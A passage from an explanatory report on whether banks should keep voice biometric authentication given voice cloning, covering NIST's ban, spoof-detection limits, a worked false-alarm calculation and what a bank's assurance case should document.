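| Santander and Halifax, United Kingdom | Accepted a BBC reporter's clone | 2024 |
| Metro Credit Union, United States | Announced a voice authentication system | June 2025 |

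Metro Credit Union, which has nearly 200,000 members, chose an Illuma product that lets members access their accounts by voice alone, according to Biometric Update. National Australia Bank planned to enrol 250,000 customers, according to FF News. Either service could have changed or closed since. NIST's ban would not have required the two Australian agencies to stop, because they are outside NIST's authority.

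### The case for giving it up

A password works because other people do not know it, but most people let others hear their voice every day. A bank can replace a stolen card or password but not a customer's voice. Some systems can cancel and replace a stored voiceprint after a data breach, but this does not help if the attacker has a recording of the customer.

Cloning makes both problems worse because even a strict verifier can accept a large share of clones, as Hong and colleagues found. OpenAI drew the same conclusion as NIST and advised businesses in April 2024 to phase out voice-based authentication. According to Mitchell, OpenAI had still not released its own voice cloning tool 16 months later.

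Adding a spoof detector is not enough to make voice authentication safe. Biometric Update's *Amazon Connect VoiceID* lists a report that Andre Kassis, a doctoral student at the University of Waterloo, used a deepfake to pass a popular system that included spoof detection. This single success does not show how often such an attack works.

The case against voice is much stronger when a voice is sufficient on its own than when it comes from a registered device. People unlock their phones with faces and fingerprints, which are also public and permanent, but someone who wants to fool a phone's face recognition needs the phone. Anyone can call a bank from anywhere and try one account after another.

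NIST's limits on repeated attempts depend on this difference. For permitted biometrics, a system without spoof detection must impose delays after five consecutive failures and stop after 50. At a false accept rate of one in 10,000, a stranger would have a 0.5% chance of success in 50 attempts. A mimic as good as the HSBC customer's twin would almost certainly succeed. NIST can allow so many attempts because the attacker would also need the physical authenticator.

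### The case for keeping it as one signal

Banks that give up voice need another way to authenticate callers, and the usual alternatives are weak. A data breach can reveal the answers to security questions, and a scammer can persuade a customer to disclose them. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* forbids agencies to prompt people to use such questions when they choose a password.

One-time codes sent by text message are also vulnerable, because an attacker can have the customer's number transferred to another phone or persuade the customer to read the code aloud. NIST classes codes sent over the phone network as "restricted", which means agencies can use them if they accept the risk, warn users and offer an alternative. It banned voice rather than restricting it in the same way. In a survey by the identity company Digidentity, 53% of British respondents considered texted codes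 insufficient against modern fraud, according to SC Media UK's *British banking customers express concerns over AI deepfake security*.

Smallman argues that cloned voices are most dangerous when scammers use them to deceive customers, and that this threatens passwords and security answers much more than biometrics. He has a point, since a customer can give away a password in a few seconds. But a scammer who keeps the customer talking also obtains a recording that can be used to clone the customer's voice.

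Nuance's 2022 presentation gave figures to support the banks' claim that voice checks reduce fraud. NatWest reported a 300% return on its investment in the first year, and another client had fewer attacks after it started using a watchlist of known fraudsters' voices. These are a supplier's success stories, and they do not separate the effect of voice checks from that of other security measures or show how well the checks work against recent voice clones.

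Unlike customer verification, a watchlist compares each caller with many fraudsters, so false alarms accumulate. If a list contains 500 voices and each comparison independently has a one in 10,000 chance of a false match, it will wrongly flag about 4.9% of genuine callers. A fraudster who speaks through a voice clone may not match their own entry, so watchlists will probably become less useful as cloning spreads.

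Convenience is a better-supported advantage, although suppliers exaggerate it. In *Voice Biometrics for Live Agents*, NICE promises a decision after half a second to three seconds of normal speech. Half a second was far too little for the networks that Shangguan and colleagues tested. Amazon's service used ten seconds by default, which is still quick, and customers can provide that much speech while explaining why they called.

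Some callers may need voice checks, which work over an ordinary phone, because they have no smartphone, no mobile signal or a poor memory for passwords. It is unclear how many people have no workable alternative. Voice checks also exclude some people, including those who have lost their voice or whose speech varies because of an illness. Someone who speaks through a synthesiser could set off the countermeasure on every call. A bank that wants to be accessible therefore needs more than one way to authenticate callers.

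Other customers may accept an extra check more readily than banks assume. *Elevated fraud risk brings friction back into fashion for European bank customers* (McConvey, 2026) reports that European consumers are increasingly willing to accept stronger checks if these clearly help prevent fraud. But in Digidentity's survey, which focused on selfie checks, 62% of respondents would tolerate at most two additional minutes.

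Compared with security questions, a voice check improves security only if failing it leads to a harder test. Lloyds asks security questions when its system does not recognise a customer's voice. An attacker who knows the answers can deliberately fail the voice check, so the check makes the account no safer against that person.

### A month with a million calls

Suppose a bank receives 1,000,000 calls in a month, 100 of them from attackers with cloned voices. Its countermeasure detects 95% of the clones and wrongly flags 2% of genuine callers. It stops 95 attacks and flags about 20,000 genuine callers, so about one alarm in 210 is real. If an agent spends two minutes on each genuine caller flagged, the false alarms take about 670 hours, roughly the monthly work of four full-time employees.

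Even these error rates may be optimistic. The leading countermeasures in ASVspoof 5 did much worse on recordings from other collections.

The bank could add a second factor, such as a prompt in an app that holds a secret key. Assume that 2% of customers cannot complete this step, perhaps because their phone battery is flat, and that 1% of attackers get past it. One genuine call in ten involves a payment. Each attacker asks for the account balance and then tries to make a payment. For simplicity, assume also that the speaker verifier accepts every clone and every customer.

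| Method | Customers asked for second factor | Customers turned away | Attackers who get a balance | Attackers who make a payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice checks only, flagged calls refused | 0 | 20,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Second factor for flagged calls | 20,000 | 400 | 6 | 6 |
| Second factor for flagged calls and all payments | 118,000 | 2,400 | 6 | 1 |
| Second factor for every call, no voice checks | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 1 | 1 |

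Asking for a second factor on flagged calls lets nearly all the wrongly flagged customers through, but it also lets about one more attack succeed. It does not stop the five clones that the countermeasure misses. Extending the second factor to all payments reduces successful thefts to about one, and nearly 90% of customers still avoid the extra step.

In the third method, the voice checks add little protection for payments, because the second factor alone would limit thefts to about one. Voice is still modestly useful as one signal, mainly on calls about balances and other information, where the bank does not want to interrupt every caller. If the bank asked for no proof on these calls, 100 attackers would get a balance, and the voice checks reduce that number to 6.

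In this example, a second factor on every call is safer than voice checks only if it stops more than 95% of attackers. If attackers could trick 30% of customers into revealing a texted code, the fourth method would let in 30 attackers instead of one. A secret key that the customer cannot read out is a better choice than a texted code.

The calculation also assumes that the two checks fail independently. But a scammer could record the customer's voice and obtain a code in the same conversation, so more attackers would get past both checks than the table shows. A bank could reduce this risk by having the app show what the customer is approving, such as a payment's amount and recipient.

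Speaker verification also makes errors. If it wrongly rejected 5% of customers, the upper limit that NIST recommends for other biometrics, it would turn away another 50,000 callers or send them to the second factor, more than twice as many as the countermeasure flags. A bank that evaluates only the countermeasure would greatly underestimate the inconvenience to customers.

The number of attacks also matters, because with one clone a month instead of 100, the bank would still wrongly flag 20,000 customers. If customers start using AI assistants to call on their behalf, the countermeasure could also flag many legitimate calls because it correctly identifies the voices as synthetic.

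### What an assurance case must document

An assurance case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. NIST requires organizations that use restricted authenticators to offer an alternative, explain the risks to users, include those risks in a risk assessment and plan a replacement. These requirements are a good starting point for an assurance case. A bank that keeps using voice to authenticate customers should also document the following.

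- What a successful voice check allows. Hearing a balance, changing a phone number and making a payment need separate justifications, because changing the number may let an attacker receive the codes for later payments.
- How the bank verifies identity at enrolment. AWS's instructions suggest asking for a mother's maiden name or a texted code before creating a voiceprint. An attacker who passes that check can enrol their own voice, and an accurate verifier will then recognise the attacker on every later call.
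- Error rates at the threshold in use. The bank should measure false accepts and false rejects on its own phone lines and for different groups of customers. To show with 95% confidence that the false accept rate is below one in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 independent comparisons without a single false accept. It needs that many for each group.
- Resistance to deliberate attacks. Tests should cover replay, voice conversion, text-to-speech and perturbations, both played into a phone and fed directly into a call. The bank should report the success rate of each method against the whole system, including speech from recent cloning tools. A robustness certificate cannot replace these tests, because it does not cover clones.
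- The expected number of false alarms. The bank should estimate this from its real call volume and a range of attack rates, and show that it has enough staff to deal with them.
- What happens after a failure. The case should cover limits on attempts for each account and across all accounts, as well as the security of every alternative. It should also show that a customer whose voice has changed can still get help.
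- How the bank will notice that the system has become less reliable. It should regularly test the system with new clones and recheck the threshold after any change to its phone lines or software. It should also set in advance the error rates at which it will stop accepting voices.
- How the bank will replace the system. AWS gave Voice ID customers a year's notice and told them that callers would have to enrol again with Pindrop, although Biometric Update described a way to transfer the voice data. A bank needs to know whether it can move its voiceprints to another supplier, how it will delete the old ones and how customers will get into their accounts in the meantime.
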